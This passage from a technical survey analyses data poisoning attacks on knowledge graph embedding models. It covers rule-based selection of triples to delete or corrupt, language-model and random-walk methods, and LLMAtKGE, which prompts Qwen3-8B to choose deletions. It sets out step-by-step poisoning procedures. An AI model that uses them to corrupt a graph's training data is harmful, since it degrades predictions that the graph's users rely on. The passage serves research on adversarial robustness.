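AnyBURL can learn longer rules, but Betz and colleagues restricted it to three forms. In the table, X, Y and Z are variables and e₁ and e₂ are fixed entities. Subjects and objects may also swap places, as in two of the examples.

| Form | General shape | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | (X, h, Y) ← (X, r, Y) | (X, related_form, Y) ← (Y, related_form, X) | 0.92 |
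| Two steps | (X, h, Y) ← (X, r₁, Z), (Z, r₂, Y) | (X, nationality, Y) ← (X, born_in, Z), (Z, located_in, Y) | 0.76 |
| With constants | (X, h, e₁) ← (X, r, e₂) | (Cheese, nutrient, X) ← (Milk, nutrient, X) | 0.86 |

One-step rules cover symmetry and inversion, and two-step rules cover composition. Rules with constants capture regularities about particular entities, for example that most nutrients in milk are also in cheese.

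Betz and colleagues left out longer rules because KGE models may not represent long paths well, in which case a long rule would do little to explain a model's prediction. They based this on earlier work by Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt (2021), *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion*, which examined queries where the results of AnyBURL and KGE models differed sharply. One query was for places that contain the city of Darwin. According to the training graph, Darwin is the capital of the Northern Territory, and Australia contains the Northern Territory. A three-step rule put Australia first with a confidence of 0.66, while the next candidate had 0.03. ComplEx ranked Australia seventh, behind the six Australian states, none of which contains Darwin. Meilicke and colleagues suggest that ComplEx treated the states as substitutes for the Northern Territory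 because their vectors are similar.

This case is just as much a problem for two-step rules, which the attack does use. The two-step rule that a place contains whatever its regions contain would also have ranked Australia first, with a confidence of 0.27. In another case, a two-step rule with a confidence of 0.45 correctly identified the producer of the first *Tomb Raider* film from the producer of its sequel. ComplEx instead ranked Angelina Jolie, the film's star, first. Meilicke and colleagues chose both cases because they were anomalous, so they cannot show how often KGE models fail to use a path, or whether its length is the reason.

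Rules with one or two steps also have the practical advantage that every triple in their bodies shares an entity with the target. Betz and colleagues, like Bhardwaj and colleagues before them, allow edits only to such triples, which excludes the middle triple of a three-step path.

### Reasoning back from the target

Deduction starts from rules and facts and arrives at a conclusion. Abductive reasoning runs the other way. It starts from a conclusion and a set of rules, and searches for facts from which the conclusion would follow. If $\Phi$ is the set of rules and $t$ the target, an explanation is a set of facts $E$ such that

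$$\Phi \cup E \models t$$

where the symbol $\models$ means "logically entails". The rules must not settle the matter by themselves, $E$ must be consistent with them, and no smaller part of $E$ may be enough. For an attack, $E$ must also consist of triples in the training graph, because the attacker cannot delete anything else.

Abduction is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Betz and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only explanations that apply one rule once. For a target (s, r, o), the attack works as follows:

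1. Take each rule whose head matches the target, and put s and o in place of the head's variables. This is called grounding the rule.
2. Look for the grounded body in the graph. For a one-step rule or a rule with constants, this means looking up a single triple. For a two-step rule, it means searching for an entity Z that links s to o.
3. Discard the rules whose body is not in the graph, and take the most confident of the rest.
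4. Delete the triple in that rule's body. If the rule has two steps, pick one linking entity at random and then delete one of the two triples at random.

In one of the paper's examples, the target is (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan), where Miyuki Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor who appears in FB15k-237. Substituting Sawashiro and Japan into the two-step nationality rule gives the body (Sawashiro, born_in, Z), (Z, located_in, Japan), and the graph contains both triples for Z = Tokyo. Other rules derive her nationality from her profession and from her living in Tokyo, but the attack selects the two-step rule, which has a confidence of 0.76. It then deletes either (Sawashiro, born_in, Tokyo) or (Tokyo, located_in, Japan), with equal probability.

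Deleting Sawashiro's birthplace should usually do more damage than deleting Tokyo's location. The graph presumably holds far more facts about Tokyo and Japan than about her, so her vector should be easier to move. Deleting Tokyo's location could also disturb predictions about other people born there, which an attacker with a single target would want to avoid. An attacker who chooses at random ignores these differences, but could count the facts about each entity without access to the model.

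The attacker has to learn the rules only once for each graph. Betz and colleagues gave AnyBURL 100 seconds to learn them. Choosing one deletion and one addition then took about 0.05 seconds per target, so the total time, including learning, is about 105 seconds for 100 targets and ten minutes for 10,000. Choosing the facts this way was slightly slower per target than comparing triple vectors and faster than comparing gradients, but both of those methods first need a trained victim model.

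### When a chain of rules would be stronger

Betz and colleagues define the "best explanation" by its weakest rule. Let $\mathrm{minc}(\Psi)$ be the lowest confidence in a set of rules $\Psi$. A set of triples $E$ is a best explanation if some $\Psi$ derives the target from it and

$$\mathrm{minc}(\Psi) \ge \mathrm{minc}(\Psi') \quad \text{whenever} \quad \Psi' \cup E' \models t$$

for any other choice of rules $\Psi'$ and triples $E'$ from the graph. The attack searches only within one-step entailment, meaning that one application of one rule must produce the target. (The rule itself may have two triples in its body.) With a single rule, the lowest confidence is simply that rule's confidence, so the most confident rule always gives the best one-step explanation.

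A chain of rules may give a better one. An example adapted from the tutorial shows how. Suppose that Marta lives in London and studied at Oxford, that the target is (Marta, speaks, English), and that AnyBURL has learned three relevant rules:

- (X, speaks, English) ← (X, studied_at, Oxford), with confidence 0.60
- (X, speaks, English) ← (X, lives_in, UK), with confidence 0.81
- (X, lives_in, UK) ← (X, lives_in, London), with confidence 0.79

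The graph does not record that Marta lives in the UK, so only the Oxford rule produces the target in one step, and the attack deletes (Marta, studied_at, Oxford). The other two rules together derive the target from the fact that she lives in London, and the weaker of them has a confidence of 0.79. By the definition, the London fact is the better explanation, but the attack misses it because the derivation takes two steps.

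This probably matters little in practice, because a rule learner can replace a chain with a single rule, here one that leads directly from London to English. According to the tutorial, the usual difficulty is that many rules, sometimes hundreds, make the same prediction. A bigger limitation is that the definition identifies the strongest single argument for the target, whereas an attacker wants the triple whose removal leaves the least support for the target.

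### Adding a false triple

To add a fact, the attack corrupts the supporting triple, which it would otherwise have deleted. It draws a random triple from the graph and picks its subject or object, so well-connected entities come up more often. It then puts this entity into the supporting triple, keeping the entity shared with the target to satisfy the neighbourhood condition. If the graph already has a triple in which the new entity plays the same role in the same relation, the attack draws again. Otherwise, it adds the corrupted triple.

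Suppose the supporting triple is (Tokyo, located_in, Japan). Japan is part of the target, so the attack keeps it and replaces Tokyo. If the attack draws Osaka and the graph already contains Osaka's location, it draws again. If it draws Carbohydrate, which has no location in the graph, it adds (Carbohydrate, located_in, Japan).

Unlike the additions of Bhardwaj and colleagues, these additions don't require vectors to choose the replacement entity. But the novelty check favours entities of the wrong type. As a result, many of the added triples, like CRIAGE's, are easy to recognize as false.

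### Whether KGE models encode the rules

The attack relies on the assumptions that a KGE model's vectors encode the graph's statistical regularities, that rules can express those regularities, and that the most confident rule leads to a triple that influences the model.

For TransE, the case for encoding is simple algebra. If the model fits Sawashiro's facts perfectly, then her vector plus the born_in vector equals Tokyo's vector, adding the located_in vector gives Japan's, and adding the nationality vector to hers gives Japan's directly. It follows that

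$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{born\_in}} + \mathbf{r}_{\text{located\_in}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{nationality}}$$

No entity appears in this equation, so a model that fits the facts about one person perfectly must also apply the rule to anyone else if it fits the facts about where they were born and where that place is. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, derive the corresponding equation for PairRE, a model that gives each relation one vector to multiply the subject by and another to multiply the object by. When they checked the relation vectors that PairRE had learned from FB15k-237, the two sides of the equation were nearly equal for place of birth, country and nationality, so PairRE had encoded essentially the same rule as in the Sawashiro example.

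However, Kim and Kim found much the same for combinations of relations with very little support. One of them corresponds to the rule that if the writer of one film acted in another, the two films are prequel and sequel. Many pairs of films meet the condition but very few are prequel and sequel, so the rule would have very low confidence, yet the vectors encoded it. A model may therefore depend on low-confidence regularities that this attack would ignore if a more confident rule applied. Kim and Kim studied distance-based models, such as TransE and PairRE, whereas Betz and colleagues attacked DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE.

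Meilicke and colleagues tested a wider range of models, using AnyBURL as a filter. For each query, they removed every candidate outside AnyBURL's top 100. If the KGE models had detected something that rules cannot express, the filter should have lowered their accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose for every model. ComplEx's MRR rose from 0.347 to 0.352 on FB15k-237 and from 0.475 to 0.490 on WN18RR. Meilicke and colleagues concluded that the models detect nothing that AnyBURL's rules cannot express.

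The test does not fully support that conclusion. A list of 100 candidates is long, and AnyBURL fills part of it using fallback rules that propose common answers without specific evidence. These rules give an attacker no useful triple to delete. The filter also used three-step rules, which the attack excludes. Most importantly, a rule may lead to the right answer even if the model reached it another way.

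A more direct test is to remove the facts behind a rule and retrain the model. Meilicke and colleagues did this for one query, about the employer of the physicist Michael Fisher. The correct answer, King's College, follows from two rules, each with a confidence of about 0.08. One rule is that people work where they studied, and the other is that people who worked at Leiden University also worked at King's College. The table gives the average rank of King's College over six training runs for ComplEx and for a simplified version of HittER, a transformer-based model.

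| Facts removed from the training graph | ComplEx | Simplified HittER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| (Fisher, studied_at, King's College) | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| (Fisher, employer, Leiden University) | 31 | 44 |
| Both | 68 | 97 |

Even rules with such low confidence led to facts that the models relied on. AnyBURL's score for King's College barely changes when one of the two facts is missing, because it takes the highest confidence among the rules that apply, and the other rule's confidence is almost as high. The KGE models combine the evidence, so losing one fact made their predictions worse. Although the two rules had nearly equal confidence, King's College fell about one place in ComplEx's ranking when one fact was removed and about 30 places when the other was. When rules are this close, an attack that picks the one with the highest confidence may be no better than one that picks at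 random. This result comes from a single query, and the ranks varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 around the average of 31.

A model may also learn a cruder rule than the one AnyBURL finds. In *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) built test graphs by applying known rules to existing graphs, so that every correct answer followed from a rule with examples in the training data. They included false answers to detect models that had learned too simple a rule, such as "every parent is a mother" instead of "a parent who gave birth is a mother". All the systems did significantly worse on these graphs than on the standard benchmarks. Some KGE models did well on patterns that their scoring functions cannot represent in theory, so the scoring function alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned.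 If the victim has learned a cruder version of a two-step rule, it may ignore one of the two triples in the body, and the attack has an even chance of deleting the ignored triple.

### Where the attack should miss

One weakness of the algorithm itself is that a two-step rule can hold through several linking entities, and the attack does not count these routes. Kim and Kim list a well-supported pattern in FB15k-237 that derives an actor's nationality from the countries of the actor's films. An actor with 20 Japanese films has 20 routes to Japan, and no two share a triple. Deleting one triple leaves 19 routes, so the rule still produces the target with the same confidence. A less confident rule with only one route might be a better choice.

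The attack also considers only one rule at a time, even when a triple supports several. Suppose triple A appears in the body of one rule with confidence 0.6, and triple B appears in the bodies of three rules with confidence 0.4 each. The attack deletes A. But if B's three rules were independent, the chance that at least one of them is right would be 1 − (1 − 0.4)³, or about 0.78, which favours deleting B.

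Sun, Shi and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, combine rules in roughly this way and criticise Betz and colleagues' attack for ignoring both multiple rules and long ones. Their method allows paths of up to three steps and discounts rules with little evidence by multiplying each rule's confidence by $n/(n+10)$, where $n$ is the number of correct predictions. This addresses another weakness, since AnyBURL by default keeps rules with only two correct predictions. A rule that made two predictions, both correct, has a confidence of 1 and would outrank the verb_group rule. After the discount, its confidence is 0.17, while the verb_group rule's is still 0.91.

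With one deletion per target, these refinements made almost no difference. *eXpath* lowered the targets' MRR by an average of 49.4% across three models and four graphs, compared with 49.2% for the simpler attack, even though Sun and colleagues also used the model's scoring function to judge which paths were relevant. One possible reason is that many rules overlap. For example, living in London and living in the UK are not independent evidence that someone speaks English. According to the tutorial, combining such rules as if they were independent exaggerates their weight.

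Sometimes no rule of the three forms leads to the target, so the attack has no triple to delete. According to the AnyBURL page, the short rules covered most of the test cases in the 2022 experiments, but its developers later found that the rules work poorly for predictions without clear signals in the data. This problem would have been hard to see in the experiments, because Betz and colleagues used only targets that the victim had ranked first in both directions, and such targets are likely to have clear signals in the data.

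Finally, these rules can provide evidence for an answer but not against its rivals. *A*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes a query that graph neural networks, which read the graph when making a prediction, answered by elimination. They ranked the right student first because they had lowered the scores of all students who already followed someone else. No fact directly supported the right answer, so a rule-based attacker would have had nothing to delete. ComplEx, a KGE model, did not learn this pattern and behaved like the rule-based method on the same data, so this weakness should matter more when attacking graph neural networks than when attacking KGE models.

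## Choosing the fact to attack with language models and random walks

Logical rules don't use the meaning of entity names, so AnyBURL would learn the same rules if someone replaced every name in the graph with a number. But most graphs contain text, at least the names of entities and relations and often a short description of each entity. Two data-only attacks use this text to find influential triples. PLM-Attack, from 2024, turns triples into text and compares them. LLMAtKGE, from October 2025, gives a language model a list of candidate triples and asks it to choose one and explain why.

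The victim model learns only from the links between entities and does not use this text either, so text can guide an attacker only where the meaning of the words matches the pattern of links.

### Comparing triples as text

PLM stands for pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text. Such a model can convert a phrase into a vector, and phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this to attack KGE models in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. As Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, describe the method, the attacker encodes triples with the language model and looks in the resulting space for the influential triple among the target's neighbours:

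$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in N(t)} d\big(E(t), E(x)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the language model, $N(t)$ is the set of training triples that share an entity with the target $t$, and $d$ is a distance between vectors. The attacker deletes $x^*$ or uses it to construct a false triple.

This resembles the instance similarity of Bhardwaj and colleagues, except that they compared vectors the victim model had learned in training. PLM-Attack needs the stronger assumption that two triples with similar meanings in English also affect each other in a model that was not trained on English text.

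WordNet often satisfies it. One target in WN18RR is (feverish, related_form, pyrexia), where related_form is short for "derivationally related form". Pyrexia is the medical term for fever, and WordNet treats it as the same entity as "feverishness". The training graph contains the reverse triple, (pyrexia, related_form, feverish). A rule learner would find it because the relation is symmetric, and a language model can find it because the two triples contain the same words.

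The assumption can easily fail in a bank's graph. An attacker can't tell from the wording alone that (Karl, deposits, Acc) is more relevant to (Karl, works_with, Joe) than (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) is. The attacker has to know that the account is connected to Joe, and only the graph shows that.

### What a random walk adds

A random walk starts at one entity, follows one of its triples at random to the entity at the other end, and repeats. If five triples lead out of an entity, the walk follows each with a probability of one fifth. Written as text, a short walk through WN18RR could be "hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish".

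*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) treated walks through social networks as sentences and trained a language-modelling algorithm on them. People who often appeared near each other in the walks received similar vectors, just as words in similar contexts do. Yang and colleagues applied the idea to a model already trained on English, which they fine-tuned, or trained further, on walks through the knowledge graph.

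Suppose two triples lead out of Karl, one to his deposit account and one to his country, and only (Acc, owned_by, Joe) leads out of the account. Half of all walks from Karl then pass through the account to Joe. After training on many of these walks, the language model should associate Karl's deposit with Joe, even though the names don't show this connection.

Walks also describe a neighbourhood compactly. As *Toward a Graph Foundation Model* (2025) explains, the number of reachable entities grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas $k$ walks of length $\ell$ record only $k\ell$ entities besides the starting point. FB15k-237 has about 38 triples per entity, so there are up to 38³, or about 55,000, three-step routes from an entity, while ten walks of 20 steps record 200 entities.

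Tan, Zhou and colleagues, in *WalkLM*, published a closely related method in 2023 that shows what fine-tuning on walks can achieve. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random node and write out its attributes, as in "A 35-year-old female patient P246".
2. Follow a random link, and append its name and the text of the node it leads to. Continue with a small chance of stopping at each step. A 5% chance, which suited their data, gives walks of about 20 steps on average.
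3. Select 15% of the words and word fragments, hide most of them, and train the language model to restore the originals. To restore the name of a disease, it has to use the patient and the hospital visit on either side.
4. Take each node's vector from the trained model.

They tested the vectors on PubMed, a graph of genes, diseases, chemicals and species, and on MIMIC-III, a graph of patients, visits and diseases from clinical records. The tasks were predicting missing links and sorting diseases into categories.

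| Task and measure | Graph | Language model alone | After training on walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing links (AUC, %) | PubMed | 61.0 | 85.7 |
| Missing links (AUC, %) | MIMIC-III | 51.4 | 82.2 |
| Disease categories (macro-F1, %) | PubMed | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Disease categories (macro-F1, %) | MIMIC-III | 66.3 | 75.2 |

AUC is the probability that a true link scores higher than a false one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Before the extra training, the language model encoded a good deal about what kind of disease each node was but almost nothing about which nodes were linked. Training on walks improved link prediction far more than disease classification. Text was still useful, since an older method that used walks without text reached only about 75% on both graphs. However, these graphs have rich attributes, and Tan and colleagues measured how well the vectors predict links, not whether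 they identify the triple that a prediction depends on.

Yang and colleagues added the random walks so that the attack would transfer better between victim models. These models use different scoring functions but learn from the same links, so a fact chosen using those links should matter to more of them than one chosen by its wording. *Mind The Margins* indirectly supports this reasoning. It removed or added triples according to how clearly a trained model separated them from false alternatives, and found that different KGE models had similar weaknesses, although the effects also depended on the graph.

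Random walks are also limited, because they show which entities are close together but not how a scoring function combines them. All of Karl's triples are in the same neighbourhood, and the attacker has to find the one that supports the target.

### Turning the attack into a multiple-choice question

LLMAtKGE criticises PLM-Attack for generalising poorly and giving no reasons. Its own attack uses Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt contains the target, a numbered list of candidate triples, and an instruction to choose the one to delete so that a KGE model "such as ConvE" can no longer predict the target. It can also include a worked example and descriptions of the entities.

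A long list of candidates would not fit in the prompt, and the developers found that the model also tended to have trouble choosing between candidates, so LLMAtKGE filters them first. For deletions, a second language model, Llama 3 8B, converts the target and its neighbouring triples into vectors, and the filter keeps the $K$ neighbours most similar to the target. The developers tried $K$ from 3 to 10 on WN18RR and from 5 to 30 on FB15k-237. Two average entities together have about eight triples in WN18RR, so a filter that keeps ten would often remove nothing. In FB15k-237 they have about 75, so the filter removes most of them.

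For an addition, LLMAtKGE finds the influential triple in the same way and then replaces one of its entities, as earlier attacks did. It takes the replacement from well-connected entities a short distance from the target:

$$C = \bigcup_{\varphi \in \{\mathrm{PR},\,\mathrm{BC},\,\mathrm{CC}\}} \mathrm{TopK}\Big\{\varphi(c) \;\Big|\; c \in N^{(3)}(s,o) \setminus N^{(1)}(s,o)\Big\}$$

$N^{(3)}(s,o)$ contains the entities within three steps of the target's subject or object. Removing the immediate neighbours, $N^{(1)}(s,o)$, leaves those that are two or three steps away. The developers reason that closer entities would mislead the victim too little and that more distant ones would be irrelevant. The filter ranks the remaining entities by three measures of centrality and combines the top $K$ from each ranking. In their standard forms, the measures are

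$$\mathrm{PR}(v) = \frac{1-\delta}{n} + \delta \sum_{u \to v} \frac{\mathrm{PR}(u)}{d(u)} \qquad \mathrm{BC}(v) = \sum_{a \neq v \neq b} \frac{\sigma_{ab}(v)}{\sigma_{ab}} \qquad \mathrm{CC}(v) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{u} \mathrm{dist}(v,u)}$$

where $n$ is the number of entities.

- PageRank (PR) is the share of its time that an endless random walk spends at $v$. At each step, the walk follows one of the $d(u)$ links out of its current entity $u$ with probability $\delta$, and otherwise jumps to a random entity.
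- Betweenness (BC) is high for entities that connect different parts of the graph. Of the $\sigma_{ab}$ shortest paths between two entities $a$ and $b$, $\sigma_{ab}(v)$ pass through $v$.
- Closeness (CC) is one divided by the average distance from $v$ to the other entities.

Combining the top 30 entities from each of the three rankings gave an average of 46 entities on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237. The total could range from 30, if the lists were identical, to 90, if they shared no entities. These figures therefore suggest substantial overlap, although the developers conclude that the rankings overlap little. The measures mostly select the same hubs, at least on WN18RR, where the developers report that all three worked about equally well.

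Choosing a hub may have an advantage that the developers do not mention. A hub's vector is hard to move, so when the victim trains on the false triple, most of the movement should be in the vector of the target's entity.

### Adding the graph's structure to the filter

A filter that compares only wording has the same weakness as PLM-Attack without walks. LLMAtKGE addresses this by training the filter's language model to classify triples as true or false, using questions of the form "Is this true: feverish derivationally related form pyrexia?" The training uses LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. It takes about three hours on WN18RR and eight on FB15k-237, on a machine with five GPUs.

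Instead of sampling walks, the filter summarises the surroundings of every entity at once. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, which records which entities share a link and also links each entity to itself, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each entity's number of links. Then

$$\tilde{A} = D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}, \qquad H^{(k)} = \tilde{A}\, H^{(k-1)}$$

$H^{(0)}$ contains a starting vector for each entity. Each multiplication by $\tilde{A}$ mixes an entity's vector with those of its neighbours, so $H^{(k)}$ carries information from up to $k$ steps away.

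In a graph with only two links, from Karl to Acc and from Acc to Joe, adding self-links brings the totals for Karl, Acc and Joe to 2, 3 and 2. After the first multiplication, Karl's vector is the sum of 1/2 of his original vector and 1/√6, or 0.41, of Acc's. After the second, it is the sum of 0.42 of his original vector, 0.34 of Acc's and 0.17 of Joe's, so it includes part of Joe's vector although no triple links the two directly.

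These multiplications have nothing to learn, so the attacker can carry them out once, in advance. Training then determines how much weight each distance gets:

$$f_{\mathrm{HoA}} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\big\Vert_{k=1}^{h}\, \alpha_k\, \mathrm{MLP}_k\big(H^{(k)}\big)\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{h} e^{\theta_j}}$$

HoA stands for high-order adjacency. Each MLP is a small neural network, the double bar joins vectors end to end, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. Another small network combines the results for the subject and the object with a vector for the relation. The filter places this network's output in front of the triple's text as a prefix for the language model.

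The starting vectors come from a TransE model that the attacker trains on the graph. LLMAtKGE is still a data-only attack, since anyone who has the graph can train TransE on it. But some of its information about the graph comes from a KGE model, so its success is not due to language models alone.

### The feverish example

The developers work through the attack on (feverish, related_form, pyrexia). The table gives the order of the five candidate deletions before and after the structural training and summarizes Qwen3-8B's comment on each.

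| Candidate | Rank by meaning | Rank after tuning | Qwen3-8B's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (pyrexia, related_form, feverish) | 3 | 1 | Chosen, because it is the inverse of the target and each supports the other |
| (pyrectic, related_form, pyrexia) | 1 | 2 | Rejected, because it concerns "pyrectic" and not "feverish" |
| (pyrexia, related_form, pyrectic) | 2 | 3 | Rejected for not affecting the target directly |
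| (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) | 4 | 4 | Rejected, because it has a different relation |
| (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) | 5 | 5 | Rejected as possibly a false fact |

The right triple to delete against DistMult is the target's mirror image, which structural training moved to the top of the list before Qwen3-8B processed any input. An attacker choosing the closest match by meaning alone would instead delete (pyrectic, related_form, pyrexia), because "pyrectic" is another word for "feverish" and the triple has the same relation and object as the target.

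Qwen3-8B's comment on the last candidate is wrong. In WN18RR, (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) means that pyrexia is a kind of symptom, which is true. The model reversed the relation, although it had just interpreted the hyperpyrexia triple correctly. The mistake did not affect its choice.

For the addition, the attack keeps "feverish" and selects a noun to replace "pyrexia" in the mirror image. The entities with the highest PageRank, betweenness and closeness were "medicine", "set up" and "information". The formula for $C$ would include all three, but none is among the 15 options in the example, so a further filter probably shortened the list. The options include "order", "maturity", "disorder", "hostility", "flaw" and "unfitness".

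Qwen3-8B searched for a noun close in meaning to "pyrexia" but with a different adjective. It selected "unfitness" over "disorder" and "flaw" because "unfitness" relates to being unwell and its adjective is "unfit". It did not select "maturity" or "hostility", which also have obvious adjectives. The attacker then inserted (unfitness, related_form, feverish).

A better reason to expect this triple to do harm is that it is the mirror image of (feverish, related_form, unfitness), a false answer that competes with the target. It should therefore work like the symmetry attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues, whatever adjectives the nouns have. However, the target's true mirror image stays in the graph, and additions to WN18RR are weak even when the attacker has full access to the victim model. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that DistMult's MRR was 0.98 after additions chosen by either the direct attack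 or CRIAGE.

### What the prompt contributes

The developers removed the worked example and the entity descriptions from the prompt to see how much each contributed to deletions on WN18RR. The table gives the MRR of the targets after the attack.

| Prompt contains | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
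| Example only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Adding the example to the bare prompt strengthened the attack on every victim except TransE. The published example has the target (telephone, verb_group, call) and an explanation that recommends deleting the reverse triple. It helps on this graph because it teaches the model to look for reverse triples. But the attack was already strong without the example, which suggests that most of its strength comes from the filter and the model's own knowledge.

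Adding descriptions to the prompt weakened the attack in most cases. The developers suggest that Qwen3-8B had already learned WordNet's definitions in training and that the filter had already used them. Either would explain why the descriptions didn't help, but not why they weakened the attack. Perhaps the longer prompt made the model give less weight to the list of candidates.

The developers' main results use the most effective prompt in the table for each victim, which is the example alone for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, and both additions for TransE. An attacker with access only to the data could not compare prompts on the victim, and would have to choose one or test them on a surrogate. The choice of prompt makes little difference for the first three victims, but for TransE it is the difference between 0.66 and 0.73.

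The length of the list mattered on FB15k-237:

| Candidates in the list | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

With five candidates, the attack did less damage to DistMult and ComplEx than random deletion, which lowered their MRR to 0.66 and 0.68. The filter had probably discarded the triples that mattered. The attack worked better with ten candidates, but increasing the number to 30 brought no consistent improvement.

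The developers attribute the weaker results on FB15k-237 partly to its denser graph, where each prediction has more support. They also point out that a language model probably learned much of WordNet's content during pre-training. *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links* (2023) raises this problem for link prediction, where a language model may recall a missing fact from its training text instead of inferring it from the graph. Recalled knowledge is still useful to an attacker, but a language model won't have seen the contents of a private graph of customers and accounts, so the attack could be weaker there than the results on WN18RR suggest.

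One alternative is to put the graph's structure in the prompt. *Revisiting Random Walks for Learning on Graphs* (2024) gave Llama 3 written records of random walks and had it classify the nodes of a large graph. Without further training, Llama 3 did better than language models that were given only each node's text. Such records could show an attacker's language model how Karl's account is connected to Joe, which a list of neighbouring triples may not show.

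### When the model wavers

LLMAtKGE sometimes fails to settle on an answer. In one case, the target was (throbbing, related_form, throb). The first candidate was the reverse triple, and the second had the same wording as the target. Qwen3-8B's output favoured the second because it was identical, then the first because the example in the prompt had favoured a reversed triple, and then alternated between them. The output includes the lines "So I'm torn" and "I'm really confused now".

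Targets come from the test set, so this one should not have been in the training graph. WordNet probably has separate entities for different senses of "throb", which look the same once the attack has turned them into words. The victim model would still distinguish them because each has its own vector. Adding a sense number or a definition to each name might resolve such cases, although descriptions weakened the attack overall.

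Partway through, Qwen3-8B also began to look for the candidate "most semantically similar" to the target, although the prompt had asked for the deletion that would do the most damage. The two criteria often select the same candidate on WN18RR, so a model could do well there by looking for similarity instead of damage.

The order of the candidates may matter too. In both cases, and in the prompt's example, the reverse triple comes first. If the filter usually puts the best candidate first, a language model that simply tended to pick the first option would do well. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that worked examples in a prompt can strengthen this tendency, including in two other Qwen3 models, while reasoning step by step greatly reduces it. Qwen3-8B reasons step by step here, which should help. Shuffling the candidates would show how much of its success depends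 on their order.

The published prompt adds to the uncertainty because its explanation recommends deleting candidate 1, but the answer below it is 3. This may be only a misprint that does not affect the results, but if the developers used the prompt as published, they gave the language model an example with the right reasoning and the wrong answer.

### Weaker transfer to TransE

On WN18RR, the MRR of TransE was still 0.66 or higher after LLMAtKGE's deletions with every prompt, while that of the other three victims was 0.34 or lower. The developers attribute this to the design of language models. Llama 3 compares vectors by multiplying them, whereas TransE adds them, so they think Llama 3's measure of similarity transfers poorly to TransE. They note that Yang and colleagues also found TransE harder to attack.

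This is not very convincing. LLMAtKGE takes its structural information from TransE vectors, which should, if anything, make it more effective against TransE. The rule-based attack of Betz and colleagues doesn't compare vectors, yet it also did much less damage to TransE than to the other three models on this graph.

The choice of targets may be a better explanation. The few WN18RR targets that Bhardwaj and colleagues could use against TransE were mostly hierarchical facts, which have no reverse fact to delete. TransE also handles symmetric relations badly, because it can fit (feverish, related_form, pyrexia) and its reverse perfectly only if the relation's vector is zero and the two entities are at the same point. If LLMAtKGE faced similar targets, it could seldom use its most effective move on this graph when attacking TransE.

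### Whether the reasons explain the victim's failure

The developers present LLMAtKGE's written reasons as one of its main advantages over earlier attacks. Their value depends on whether they are faithful or merely plausible. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how a model reached its decision, and a plausible explanation as one that sounds reasonable to people but may not be faithful. In LLMAtKGE, Qwen3-8B chooses the triple, and the victim is a separate model whose prediction the attack degrades.

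Researchers disagree about how well language models explain their own choices. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on these explanations because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about how that process works. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, though 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations. Explanations from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters,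 misled every predictor 15.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

In the same experiment, explanations from an outside model that had given the same answer were less useful than a model's own explanations, even when the outside model was stronger. Qwen3-8B is also an outside model to the KGE victim and has even less information about it. It has no access to the victim's scores, and it works from text that the victim does not use.

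Qwen3-8B's reason for deleting (pyrexia, related_form, feverish) is that the two directions support each other. This is true of DistMult and follows from its scoring function, but Qwen3-8B did not derive it from that function. The prompt does not identify the victim, so Qwen3-8B would give the same reason if the victim were TransE, which responds differently to symmetric relations. Its reason for adding "unfitness" is weaker still, because it concerns the adjectives that English forms from nouns, and a model trained on links alone can represent that only through the links.

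Retraining can show whether the attack picked the right triple. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) defines a necessary explanation as the smallest set of facts whose removal, after retraining, makes the prediction false, and equates this with faithfulness. LLMAtKGE's deletions often meet part of that standard by making the prediction false, since only 14% of DistMult's targets on WN18RR ranked first after the most effective attack. This result supports the choice of triple but does not test the reasons given for it. The misreading of the symptom triple shows that a good choice can come with a bad reason.

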